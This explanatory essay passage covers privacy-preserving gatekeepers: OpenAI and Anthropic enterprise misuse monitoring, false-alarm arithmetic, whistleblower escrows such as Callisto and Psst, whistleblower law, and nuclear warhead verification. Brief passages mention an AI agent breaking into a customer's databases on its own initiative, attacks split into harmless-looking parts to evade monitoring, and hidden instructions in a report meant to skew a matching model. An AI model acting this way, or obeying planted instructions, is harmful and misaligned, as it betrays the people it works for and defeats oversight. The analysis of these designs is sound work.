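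| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the conversations are | Customer's cloud storage (or OpenAI's, encrypted) | Customer's cloud storage |
| What the system stores | Flagged exchanges and a sample of others | Prompts and responses, for 30 days |
| Who reads them automatically | OpenAI's software | Anthropic's software, which a cloud company may operate |
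| What the customer receives | Full alert | Safety Case without the text |
| What the AI company's staff receive | Category and severity | No conversations; flags go to the customer |
| Status in late November 2026 | Phased rollout since 22 September | Public beta |

### Who should hear about a violation

Both systems alert the customer, but OpenAI also gets a label it can act on. Anthropic's announcement describes no such label, and says flags go directly to the customer, whose people "take it from there".

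If a thief has stolen an employee's password, the customer is the right one to tell, because it can cancel the password within minutes. An AI company that saw only a label would have to guess what was going on. The customer is also the right one to tell if an agent has started breaking into the customer's internal databases on its own initiative. Companies already have security teams that deal with both kinds of incident.

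But the customer may be the one breaking the rules. If the managers of a small company were using Claude to attack competitors, a Safety Case would only alert them that Anthropic's software had detected the attacks. Anthropic still has some protection, because its models continue to check individual requests and it decides which organizations are eligible. A large bank is also unlikely to be a criminal enterprise. These protections are weakest against a customer who looks respectable and splits an attack into harmless-looking parts, which is the kind of attack the new monitoring is meant to detect.

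The chemical plant is a simpler case of the same problem. A gatekeeper that reported excess discharges only to the plant's managers would help an honest company find a faulty valve, but it would be useless to the inspector if the managers already knew about the valve. To help the inspector, the alert has to reach someone the company doesn't control.

Even a short label reveals something about the customer, and several labels together reveal more, as is true of permitted answers in general. If a law firm's account produced a dozen biological alerts in one month, OpenAI could guess that the firm had a client who worked with dangerous microbes. That might interest an AI company considering the same market. Using fewer categories would reveal less, but would also give OpenAI less information for deciding whether to suspend an account.

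Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, compared the companies' positions in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), published a week before Anthropic changed course. In Gogia's view, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. Gogia added that zero data retention moves the work of investigating to the customer rather than removing it. Both companies' designs have worked this way since September.

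### The software still reads everything

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes "our employees can't see it" from "our systems can't see it". The AI company's software has to decrypt the conversations to scan them, wherever they are stored. The customer has to trust that the software does nothing else with them, and that the next version won't either.

In early September, the article also criticized both companies for not explaining in technical detail how their software would read data that their staff couldn't, not disclosing their specific criteria for calling something unsafe, and not publishing independent audits of their designs.

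OpenAI has since published a technical white paper, which its documentation cites, and both companies have put their systems into use. The lack of an audit is harder to make up for with documents, because a description of the software doesn't prove that the company is running it. Pogorelec's account of Anthropic's public beta in late November mentions no outside audit, but reports the company's assurances that its staff can't review the content and that nobody will use it for training.

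Remote attestation could replace some of this trust. The detection software would run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the customer would release its key only to a program with the right fingerprint. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the team at OpenAI that builds such infrastructure, suggests that confidential computing and attestation can give stronger guarantees than a policy alone, and that these guarantees can be audited. Tetali also lists difficulties with these designs, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

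Updates are awkward because a detector has to change whenever attackers change their methods. If the company updates it every week, the customer has to approve a new fingerprint every week or let the company approve its own changes. Publishing the code would let anyone check it, but attackers could then practise against it, as with other attested filters. As a compromise, an auditor accepted by both sides could read each version in private and publish only its fingerprint. The customer would then have to trust the auditor to keep up with the updates.

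Courts may also demand stored records. In a copyright suit last year, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never kept their data. Now those customers may hold up to 30 days of records that exist because an AI company wanted them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has said whether those records could be obtained in a suit against it.

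### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose that one account in 10,000 is abusive. A detector catches 99% of abusive accounts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. These figures are invented, and 99% would be good for a detector of this kind. In a million accounts, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abusive accounts | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Honest accounts | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

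The detector flags 10,098 accounts, of which 99 (just under 1%) are abusive. The rest belong to honest customers flagged by mistake. These errors outnumber the correct flags because there are far more honest customers than abusive ones.

In general, if *b* is the share of accounts that are abusive, *s* the share of abusive accounts that the detector catches, and *f* the share of honest accounts that it flags, the chance that a flagged account is abusive is

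*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Catching every abuser (*s* = 100%) would raise the chance that a flagged account is abusive only from 0.98% to 0.99%. Reducing false alarms would help much more, since if the detector wrongly flagged only one honest account in 10,000, about half of the flagged accounts would be abusive.

False alarms also build up over time. If an honest account has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each 30-day period, and the periods are independent, it has about an 11% chance of at least one in a year. In practice, the alarms would probably fall repeatedly on the same customers, who might be flagged every month while most others never are. For example, a firm that tests its clients' computer defences asks about break-ins every day, and a toxicologist asks about poisons.

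A reviewer can usually sort this out by reading the conversation. Suppose the reviewer also recognizes 99% of the abusive accounts and wrongly condemns 1% of the honest ones, and that these mistakes are independent of the detector's. After the review, 98 abusive accounts and about 100 honest ones remain, so the chance that a suspect is guilty rises from 1% to about 50%. A third check of the same quality would raise it to 99%. A second program that reads the same text would add little if it made the same mistakes as the first, but a person who can phone the employee and ask what the project was can get new information.

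Someone who sees only a label can't do any of this. A flagged account is about 98 times as likely to be abusive as the average one, but it is still almost certainly honest. If OpenAI suspended every flagged account, it would cut off 101 honest customers for each abuser, and if it ignored the alerts, it would let the 99 abusers continue. The severity rating may help if severe alerts are wrong less often, but then the company has to trust the detector's assessment of its own reliability.

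The customer can read the conversations, so it does most of the checking. A bank with 50,000 employee accounts and the same error rates would have about 500 false alarms and five real ones. At half an hour each, the false alarms would take 250 hours of staff time. A security team that finds nothing wrong a hundred times in a row may also stop looking carefully, and an AI company that receives no conversations would have trouble noticing this.

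Factory compliance would be easier for a gatekeeper to check, because violations are more common there. If one plant in five breaks its permit, about 96% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. An inspector could also ask the gatekeeper to release only the one meter reading over 50 kilograms, which would prove the violation without revealing the rest of the log. A single number can seldom prove misuse of an AI model, because the evidence is in the conversation, which may be among the customer's most confidential information.

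### How a customer could appeal

OpenAI lets customers investigate an alert in their own systems and then choose whether to share anything. A company that lost access because of an alert about cyberattacks could look up the flagged exchange, find that its engineers were testing its own servers, and send OpenAI the exchange with a contract showing who owns them.

This could go wrong in several ways. The company might edit the exchange before sending it. OpenAI could detect this by keeping a fingerprint of each record in its index, because an edited record would no longer match. The company might also send one innocent exchange out of a pattern of forty. To judge the pattern, OpenAI would need to know which forty exchanges the software had connected, and the company would have to disclose them all. The records also expire after 30 days, so a company that wanted to appeal would have to start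 before then or keep its own copy.

Customers with the strongest legitimate reasons for secrecy have the hardest time clearing their names. A law firm, for example, may be forbidden to show OpenAI a privileged document, even one that would prove its innocence. A guilty customer would also refuse to share its records. If OpenAI treats refusal as suspicious, it penalizes the kind of customer it built the system for, but if it doesn't, an abuser can refuse and continue the abuse.

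A gatekeeper could help with the appeal. The two sides could agree on a question, such as whether the flagged exchanges concern only computers that the customer owns, and let a model inside a TEE read the records and answer "yes" or "no". In a similar demonstration of CORDE, a second agent traced a leak for the provider without revealing the leaked number. For serious cases, the two sides could instead use a person they both accept, such as a lawyer with the right clearance. That would be slow and expensive, but few cases should need it if the customer has already dismissed the obvious mistakes.

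The customer also needs to be able to appeal to a person who can overrule the software. If the alert shows only a category and a severity, an employee at the AI company who wants to help has nothing to compare with the customer's explanation. The employee could judge the appeal better if the alert also gave the reason in a sentence or two without naming confidential facts, for example that the account had asked about disabling three security products within a week. Even this would reveal more than a category does, so the customer should be able to read the reason before deciding whether to send it.

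### Answers for researchers and regulators

AI companies are also on the other side of this arrangement, when outsiders want to check them. OpenMined, a non-profit organization founded by Andrew Trask, has tried to make such checks possible without giving outsiders a copy of the data. Its library PySyft works roughly as follows:

1. A company puts its data on a server that it controls and gives the researcher a mock dataset, with the same columns but invented values.
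2. The researcher writes a program and tries it out on the mock data.
3. The researcher submits the program, and somebody at the company reads it and approves or rejects it.
4. The server runs an approved program on the real data and returns only the result.

This is a fixed computation with a human gatekeeper. The researcher can write a new program after seeing each result, so they don't have to foresee every question. But the company has to spend time reviewing every program, and the reviewer has to notice when a harmless-looking total would identify somebody.

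The Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes used PySyft to study recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which posts or videos people see. The first trials took place at LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion. Outside researchers submitted programs that analyzed the sites' recommendations, and received the results instead of users' records.

When a government tests an AI model for dangerous knowledge, both sides have secrets to protect, whereas in a recommender audit only one does. The developer won't hand over the model, and the testers don't want to reveal their questions, partly because the developer could train the model to do well on them. OpenMined ran a pilot of such a test with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The model and the questions went into a TEE, and only the evaluation's results came out. The partners used a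 small, publicly downloadable model (GPT-2) and a public set of biology questions in place of real secrets. The pilot showed that the procedure works, but it didn't test whether either side would trust it with something valuable.

The ARC Prize Foundation could have used such a procedure in June. It wanted to test Fable 5 without letting Anthropic keep its puzzles, and a TEE that erased them after the test would have allowed this. But running a model that large in a TEE for outsiders would have taken far more work than running GPT-2, and Anthropic would have had to do most of it.

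These projects depended on companies agreeing to take part. In PySyft's usual arrangement, the company can reject a program because it would reveal private data or because the answer would be embarrassing, and the researcher may not be able to tell which. An environmental agency couldn't work under those terms. It would need the legal power to make a company answer a question, and an independent party to decide whether the program would give the agency more information than the law allows. It would also have to check that the company's data was authentic and complete.

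## Whistleblowing: proving wrongdoing while protecting sources and secrets

An environmental agency can ask a gatekeeper only about records the agency knows exist, so it may still need someone inside the company to tell it where to look. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites research finding that whistleblowing uncovered 40% of fraud in other industries, while internal audits uncovered 16.5%.

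Suppose a technician at the chemical plant has copied 30 emails showing that managers knew about the solvent leak. A journalist will want to see them before publishing. But the emails list everyone who received them, so showing them could identify the technician. They also contain a customer's confidential formula, and copying them may have broken the technician's contract or the law.

The journalist also has to confirm that the source works at the plant. Trapp, in *Selfhood in the Shadows*, points out that every extra detail the journalist learns about a source is a risk, because a court may later order the journalist to reveal it. Sources are safest when the journalist doesn't know who they are, but that also makes them hardest to believe.

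### Two ways a gatekeeper could help

Gooen suggests that a whistleblower could give evidence to a gatekeeper that confirms only a high-level fact, for example that soldiers committed a war crime. The public would learn about the crime without learning where the unit was or how it operates.

Gooen also suggests giving journalists the gatekeeper itself, in a single transfer. Investigations can take months, and each message or meeting gives the employer another chance to notice. The journalist can keep asking the gatekeeper questions after the source has broken off contact.

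The source's help is valuable, though. Mark MacGann, a former Uber executive, carried two suitcases of hard drives, phones and documents to a Geneva hotel in 2022 to meet a reporter. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers* quotes an editor who says that facts are easier to check when someone like MacGann will explain the documents, but that such sources are rare. A gatekeeper could explain what the documents contain, but not what happened in meetings that nobody wrote down.

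The gatekeeper also needs a host. If the journalist ran it on a newsroom computer, they could open the files, and so could a thief or a court. It would need a trusted execution environment (TEE) or a host that both sides accept. The source also loses control of the files after the transfer. If the technician later realizes that one email identifies them, they can't remove it without getting back in touch.

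In both of these uses, a person has decided to disclose something. It is a separate question whether an AI model that finds signs of a crime during other work should report its user to the authorities on its own initiative. Gooen describes a gatekeeper that only answers questions, under a policy the source chose.

### How true answers can point to the source

Suppose the plant has 400 employees, and the technician's policy lets the gatekeeper confirm facts about the leak but not name staff or quote documents. The journalist asks three questions, gets "yes" each time, and publishes the answers.

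| Question | Employees who knew |
| --- | --- |
| Did any manager know about the leak before 12 March? | 40 |
| Did the company test the river afterwards? | 12 |
| Did managers discuss whether to tell the agency? | 5 |

Each answer looks fairly safe, since at least five people could have supplied it. But perhaps only six people knew both of the first two facts, and only two of those six knew the third. If the company assumes a single source, it has two suspects.

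The gatekeeper could refuse any answer that would leave fewer than, say, ten people who knew everything published so far. It would have to estimate that number from the emails, but the company has better information. For example, an email may have gone to 40 people, while the company's server may show that only four opened it. The gatekeeper also can't count people who heard the information in conversation, although they would make the source safer.

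Refusals also reveal information. If the gatekeeper replied that too few people knew about the discussion, the journalist would learn that there had been one. To avoid this, the gatekeeper would have to give the same reply whether it was withholding a fact or had no record of one, so the journalist couldn't tell which.

A company that expects leaks can also send each recipient a slightly different version of a document. A gatekeeper that paraphrases would hide differences in wording but would repeat a date or figure the company had changed for one person.

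The answers are probably most useful as leads. Once the journalist knows that the company tested the river, they can ask the laboratory or the agency about the tests and publish only what others confirm. This also helps readers, who can't assess a bare "yes" from a machine. The journalist still has to establish that the emails are genuine. Mail servers sign outgoing messages, so a gatekeeper could check that the company's server sent an email and that nobody changed it later. An email that never left the company may have no signature.

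### Sealed reports that open together

A source is in less danger if several people come forward together. Trapp reports that over 70% of whistleblower complaints end in dismissal or withdrawal, and a company can discredit one employee more easily than five. But somebody has to go first, and MacGann waited many months hoping a colleague would.

In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) propose an allegation escrow, which needs no language model. An intermediary holds a report unread and forwards it only when a set number of other people have made allegations against the same person. Their main example is sexual harassment at universities, but they also apply the idea to corporate and government misconduct.

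The escrow helps with false reports as well as missing ones. After a public accusation, investigators have to ask whether later accusers copied the first. People who deposit sealed reports don't know whether anyone else has, so if two reports describe the same unusual behaviour, each makes the other more credible, unless the accusers agreed on their stories beforehand.

The main drawback is that some reports never match another. Ayres and Unkovic call these orphaned, and warn that an escrow could do harm if people who would otherwise have complained openly used it instead. They would therefore let depositors file an ordinary complaint at any time.

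Reports are more likely to match when more people know about the wrongdoing. Suppose 12 employees know about the leak, and each of the technician's 11 colleagues independently has a 10% chance of depositing a report. If the escrow requires two matching reports, the chance that the technician's report is released is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 69%. If it requires three, the chance falls to about 30%. If only three employees know and two reports are enough, it is 19%. So an escrow helps least when few people know about the wrongdoing, which is also when a source is easiest to identify.

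### Callisto, CATCH and Psst

Callisto, a non-profit, runs an escrow for survivors of sexual assault and harassment who have a US university email address. A survivor enters the state where the incident happened, contact details, and a unique identifier for the perpetrator, such as a phone number or social media account. If a second survivor enters the same identifier, a lawyer reviews the match and contacts each survivor separately. According to Rajan, who presented the system for Callisto, the lawyer can decrypt an entry only after such a match.

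By summer 2022, Callisto was available to over half a million students on 38 campuses, according to its *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault*. Callisto opened to every US college in 2023. Its *Our Impact* reports accounts from 49 states and some matches of three or more survivors, but gives no total.

The US military does publish totals for its own escrow, the Catch a Serial Offender program (CATCH). Its matching rule is looser than Callisto's. Under *Procedures for the Catch a Serial Offender (CATCH) Program* (2025), from the military's sexual assault prevention office (SAPR), trained investigators compare suspect and incident details with other entries and with law-enforcement databases. Entries stay active for ten years, and a victim can decline to take part even after a match. MyChesCo's *Military Assault Estimates Fall, but Most Cases Go Unreported* reports 203 matches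 from 3,571 submissions since 2019, or about one for every 18. In fiscal 2025 there were 48 matches from 572 submissions, or about one for every 12. The higher rate may come partly from the growing number of older entries that a new one can match.

Psst, a non-profit founded in 2024, applied the idea to whistleblowing in technology companies and government. It opened an online "safe" in January 2025. Depositors can choose to talk to a lawyer now, talk to one only if there is a match, or store a dated record that nobody else can read.

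The first version of the safe matches reports by company and area of work, which Psst says it leaves unencrypted for its lawyers. If a report matches another and its depositor asked for advice if there was a match, the lawyers decrypt the report and contact the depositor. They don't tell matched depositors who the others are, and TIME reports that Psst introduces them only if both consent. The unencrypted facts pose a small risk, since "chemical plant, emissions testing" might describe only three people.

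GIJN reports that Psst received about 100 requests for help in its first year, including 55 submissions to a test version of the safe. At least one employee had matched with a colleague. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away, so they have used the safe mainly to reach legal help, and matching has barely been tested.

Psst's lawyers hold the key to every report, so depositors have to trust them and their ability to resist a court order. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab has built a prototype that reduces this dependence:

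1. The technician's own device encrypts the report so that only the chosen recipient, such as Psst's lawyers, can read it.
2. The device splits the encrypted report into fragments and sends them to servers that different organizations run.
3. The technician tags the report with the company and the type of problem.
4. When enough reports have the same tags, each server sends its fragment to the recipient.
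5. The recipient combines the fragments and decrypts the report. Some fragments are spares, so one faulty or dishonest server can't block the release.

If the servers conspired to release a report early, they would have only encrypted text. The recipient can't read the report early without the fragments, which are stored elsewhere.

The lab also built ways for people to prove where they work without giving their name. In one, a program generates a random grocery list, which the technician emails from their work account to their personal one. The technician then uploads the email, and the program checks the company's signature and the list. The employer sees only that someone emailed themselves a shopping list. However, the program's code is public, so a suspicious employer could search its outgoing mail for lists like those the program generates. Another method relies on LinkedIn having already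 verified many people's work email addresses. It also works for former employees who verified theirs before leaving.

The company could still use the safe itself by asking a loyal manager, who can prove they work there, to deposit an invented report about the leak. If Psst's lawyers then contacted the manager about a match, the company would learn that somebody else had reported the leak. The lawyers could reduce this risk by questioning each depositor before revealing why they had called.

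An escrow also has to stay in business for as long as it holds reports. Callisto announced in September 2024 that it would probably have to close for lack of money. Donors saved it, and Callisto says the entries stayed encrypted throughout. Probable Causation's *Spurring scalable innovation* explains that Callisto had originally meant to charge universities, but they did not want to pay for bad news about their students. Companies would probably be just as reluctant to fund an escrow for reports against themselves.

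### What a language model would add

Misconduct at a company has no identifier, such as a phone number, that either matches or doesn't. One worker might report "solvent going down the storm drain at night" and choose the tag "environment". Another might report "strange readings at the outfall after we flush line 2" and choose "equipment". Both reports probably describe the same problem, but an escrow that compares tags would keep them sealed. It would also release two unrelated reports if both were tagged "fraud".

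Ayres and Unkovic say that deciding whether two reports are similar enough to forward together is perhaps the hardest part of running an escrow. If one student accuses a professor of demanding sex for grades and another accuses the same professor of telling crude jokes in lectures, forwarding both reports would leave the first student nearly as exposed as if they had complained alone. Holding the reports back could mean that neither is ever forwarded and the professor goes on harassing people.

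A model inside a TEE could read the sealed reports and output only whether two of them match. The Harvard lab has considered running a fixed matching program in a TEE. A model could also ask each depositor, when they write their report, what kind of match would be enough for them to come forward.

The model might help even more when each source has only a fragment of the evidence. Jennifer Gibson, Psst's co-founder, told GIJN that people who come forward have "fewer and fewer big pieces of the puzzle". One employee may know that a valve was dripping, and another that the plant has been buying more solvent than usual. No fixed rule would connect their reports, because they allege different things and both employees may be unsure that anything is wrong, but a model that had read both reports might connect them.

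If the model wrongly matched two reports, however, a lawyer would read an account whose author wanted it kept sealed until somebody else had spoken. The 55 submissions to Psst's safe make 1,485 possible pairs, so a model that wrongly matched 1% of them would produce about 15 false matches. Psst has mentioned only one real match. Comparing only reports about the same company would remove most of those pairs, but some false matches could remain. A hostile depositor could also hide instructions in a report to make the model match it with every other report about the company.

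The model should therefore only suggest matches, and a lawyer should check them, starting with a short summary that leaves out identifying details. This makes the escrow more flexible without letting the model decide to release anything to the outside world.

### What the law protects

Most whistleblower laws are written for reports of lawbreaking, such as a technician's report that a plant broke its discharge permit. But employees of AI companies often worry about dangers that no law forbids yet. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a June 2024 open letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down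 after press coverage.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first US state law to protect AI whistleblowers specifically. It covers warnings about catastrophic risk, which according to Ganz and Koch means a foreseeable and material risk that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. The harm must also occur in one of the ways the law lists. Someone who warned of a flaw that could injure 20 people would have to rely on other laws. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* adds that SB 53 defines employees more narrowly than SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed.

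The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, passed in 2019, protects people who report possible breaches of EU law in general. The body that receives a report must acknowledge it within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. The EU's AI Act adds protections for people working with AI companies, and in November 2025 the EU opened a secure online tool for their reports.

The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), introduced by Republican Chuck Grassley and five senators from both parties, went to a committee in May 2025 and was still there in June 2026, according to Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 1792* (2026). The bill would protect workers who take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss, and would give those who suffer retaliation their jobs back with double back pay.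 In early December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three newer bills that would create a federal regulator for advanced AI. None would override stronger state laws, so they should leave California's protections in place where those are stronger.

It seems to be an open question whether giving documents to an AI system counts as a protected report. Neither Ganz and Koch's guide for legislators nor Transformer's review of the law addresses it. Ganz and Koch want the law to protect reports to managers, attorneys general, government agencies, the police and members of Congress. They don't recommend protecting disclosures to the public, because that would be unprecedented in the US.

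How the law treats a deposit probably depends on who operates the gatekeeper. If the attorney general's office did, a court might treat a deposit as a report to that office. A deposit with a newspaper's gatekeeper looks more like an ordinary leak, and uploading the emails to a commercial chatbot might be only a breach of contract. Psst avoids some of this uncertainty by using lawyers. Depositors who ask for contact confirm that they are seeking legal advice, which Psst says keeps their information privileged. Ayres and Unkovic warn that an escrow that sends reports to the media could itself be sued for defamation.

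Sealed reports can also make retaliation harder to prove. If the company fires the technician while their report is waiting for a match, the technician would have to show that whistleblowing contributed to the dismissal to win a retaliation case under the standard that Ganz and Koch recommend. The company could reply that it knew of no report. Ganz and Koch would also protect people whose employer merely believes that they are whistleblowers or are likely to become whistleblowers, which would help if the technician could prove that the company had suspected them.

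### How gatekeepers could make whistleblowing harder

Gooen accepts that companies could also use gatekeepers to prevent leaks, and guesses that the technology will make whistleblowing harder overall.

Today, the technician can browse a shared folder and come across an email about the leak. If the company put its records behind a gatekeeper, the technician could ask which valve to replace and get its number, but would never see the managers' discussion and would have no folder to copy. If they did ask about the leak, the gatekeeper would log the question. Once a newspaper reported the leak, the company could search the log for everyone who had asked about it.

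Employers have been making leaks harder even without AI gatekeepers. Frances Haugen photographed internal Facebook documents to leak them, and Gibson believes the technology industry responded by locking down its information and watching employees more closely. In a webinar that GIJN covered, MacGann said that trips like the one with the suitcases won't happen anymore, partly because employers now monitor their staff so intensely.

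Tighter access would also weaken the escrows. If a gatekeeper cut the number of employees who knew about the leak from 12 to three, the technician's chance of a match would fall from 69% to 19%, on the same assumptions as before. Employees who knew less would also be less sure they had anything to report.

The company can give good reasons for all this, because the gatekeeper that hides the managers' emails from the technician also hides the customer's formula from a competitor's spy. An outsider can't easily tell which of the two the company intended.

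Companies could also offer a gatekeeper as a safe internal channel for complaints, but their employees might not trust it. *AI Companies*, from the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), reports that some employees of AI companies suspect that reporting would be useless or even a trap. According to one former insider, managers would automatically learn who had attended training on how to report. An employee who believes that is unlikely to report anything through software those managers run.

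If inspectors could query a company's records directly through a gatekeeper, whistleblowers may matter less in the case of the leak, since an inspector could ask whether any manager knew. But no gatekeeper can search a second set of books that the company never deposited. An employee who has seen those books may be the only person who can reveal them, and fewer employees will have seen them if the company lets staff see only what they need for their work.

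## Treaty monitoring: showing compliance without exposing state secrets

Nobody can order a nuclear power to show a rival its warheads the way a court can order a company to open its books. American and Russian treaties avoided this problem by limiting missiles and bombers, which are much easier to count. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) points out that New START, the last of these treaties, didn't limit short-range weapons or warheads in storage. The treaty expired in February 2026.

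Under a treaty on warheads themselves, inspectors would have to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead. A detector can pick up a warhead's radiation through the container, but the readings can also reveal the amount and arrangement of the nuclear material inside. Arms-control engineers have therefore been building gatekeepers for warheads since the late 1980s. Their experience is probably the best guide to whether rival states would accept an AI gatekeeper.

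### A box that shows only a light

Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes an information barrier that the two countries designed together:

1. The host (the state that owns the weapon) presents a sealed container and declares which radioactive material is inside.
2. A detector records the energies of the gamma rays that come out. Each radioactive material has its own pattern of energies.
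3. An electronic unit compares the readings with the pattern of the declared material.
4. A green light means that the material is there. A red light means that it is missing or that there is too little of it.
5. The unit deletes the readings.

A barrier can use an attribute test, which checks agreed properties such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or a template test, which compares the object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) notes that a host who knows the thresholds of an attribute test also knows which ways of cheating will pass. If the threshold is two kilograms of plutonium and the warhead contains four, the host can remove almost half and still pass. A template test would detect this, but it requires the barrier to store a reading of the reference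 warhead, and that reading is secret.

### The Trilateral and UK-Norway initiatives

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on placing plutonium from weapons under international inspection. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative on the IAEA Verification* (2014), a seminar report from a research centre in Vienna, describes the plan. A barrier would check whether plutonium was present, which isotopes it contained, and its mass. Inspectors would then seal the container, follow it to a plant that converted the plutonium into an unclassified form, and check it again there.

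American researchers built a prototype and demonstrated it to a Russian delegation. They first measured two unclassified plutonium samples openly, so the visitors could see that the system worked. Then they switched to secure mode and measured a component of a nuclear weapon. Finally, still in secure mode, they remeasured a sample the Russians chose, to show that the answers were consistent. The system shut down if anyone tried to breach the barrier.

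By 2002 both countries had new administrations, which declared the initiative a success and ended it. They left each state to negotiate an agreement with the IAEA, but VCDNP reports that no such negotiations took place.

Britain and Norway tested two prototypes of their box in Norway in June 2009. To avoid spreading real secrets, they swapped roles. Norway played Torland, a nuclear power, and Britain played Luvania, a state without nuclear weapons whose inspectors came to watch Torland dismantle an "Odin" bomb. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium. The inspectors used the box four times and got a green light each time.

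The box was a small part of the exercise. Torland collected the inspectors' phones and watches, gave them numbered note pads, and read their notes before they left the secure area. The inspectors marked the seals with glitter in glue, which made a random pattern that nobody could copy, and later compared photographs of the pattern. Some seals peeled off the painted walls. At times the inspectors outnumbered their hosts, and some could have taken measurements unsupervised.

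The green light also didn't settle the main question of whether the container held an Odin bomb, because the presence of cobalt doesn't prove that. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the initialization problem. Inspectors can follow an object through every stage of dismantlement without knowing whether it was a weapon at the start. The two governments also warn that harmless answers can become sensitive when combined, and suggest that a host might collect all of the inspectors' requests before giving final agreement to any.

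### Why both sides distrusted the same box

The host fears that the box will leak its readings, while the inspector fears that it contains a hidden switch that turns the light green. Each wants to be the last to examine it, but an inspector who takes the box home could search it for stored readings, and a host who keeps it before the inspection could tamper with it. In the British-Norwegian design, inspectors could ask the host to replace any module before the inspection, and then take the removed module apart. After the inspection, they could check every module except the one that had processed the data, which is where a hidden switch would be most useful to a cheating host.

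Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, concluded that almost thirty years of research had produced no viable and widely accepted system. They proposed using electronics so old and simple that little could be hidden in them. Their prototype runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor has about 4,200 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one, and hobbyists have mapped them all. The processor's designers are very unlikely to have planted a weakness for use against warhead inspectors decades later. The prototype detected subtle differences between radioactive sources in two to three minutes.

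Kowitt and colleagues went further and built a barrier with no processor or software. It has about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and single transistors, which both sides can X-ray or take apart. Only 15 of them carry the detector's raw signal.

The circuit counts neutrons from a beam that passes through the object. Uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons, absorbs neutrons strongly at certain energies, and lower-energy neutrons arrive later. The circuit therefore counts neutrons only during a 4-microsecond window, when uranium-235 should have absorbed many of them, and a second window used for comparison. The ratio of the two counting rates was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard errors.

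To guard against tampering, Kowitt and colleagues suggest that the inspectors supply *n* copies of the equipment and the host take apart all but two. If the inspectors have tampered with two copies, the chance that both are left intact is 2/(*n*(*n* − 1)), or about 2% with ten copies. This figure applies only if cheating requires two tampered copies, because a single tampered copy among ten would be left intact 20% of the time.

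The test used simple metal plates and no plutonium, and the barrier has not yet been tested against a fake made of the right material in the wrong shape. Measuring something else requires adjusting or rebuilding the circuit. Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has yet tried, under an arms-control agreement, to prove to another that it has dismantled a nuclear weapon.

These engineers made the gatekeeper easier to trust by simplifying it. A language model would make it harder to trust, because the model runs on chips with billions of transistors and has billions of weights whose individual purposes nobody knows.

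### Comparing warheads without measuring them

A barrier takes sensitive readings and then has to protect them. Glaser and colleagues proposed a zero-knowledge method that avoids taking such readings, and explained it with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair. If Bob now counts 7,341 marbles in each bucket, he can be fairly confident that the bags matched. But he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets, so he can't tell how many came from the bags.

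*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) applies the method to warheads, with neutrons in place of marbles. A neutron beam shines through the warhead onto a row of detectors filled with a gel in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. Before the inspection, the host secretly preloads each detector with some bubbles. Suppose the two sides have agreed on a total of 1,200. Where the warhead is thick and lets through only enough neutrons for 400 bubbles, the host preloads 800. Where it lets through enough for 900, the host preloads 300. If the warhead is genuine, every detector ends up with about 1,200 bubbles, the number the beam would produce on its own if it passed through empty air. The counts vary by chance by about 35 either way, and this variation also reveals nothing about the warhead.

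A dishonest host could preload the detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the host has to prepare a set of detectors for every object, including a reference warhead that the inspector has chosen, perhaps from a deployed missile. The inspector then decides at random which set goes with which object. If the host presents *n* − 1 fakes and one genuine reference, and a mismatch escapes notice with probability β, the host gets away with it with probability

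1/*n* + β(1 − 1/*n*).

For ten objects and β = 0.1, a cheating host has a 19% chance of escaping detection. A second independent round would reduce this to under 4%. Cheating also risks revealing secrets, because a mismatch leaves a pattern in the bubbles that may show part of the design.

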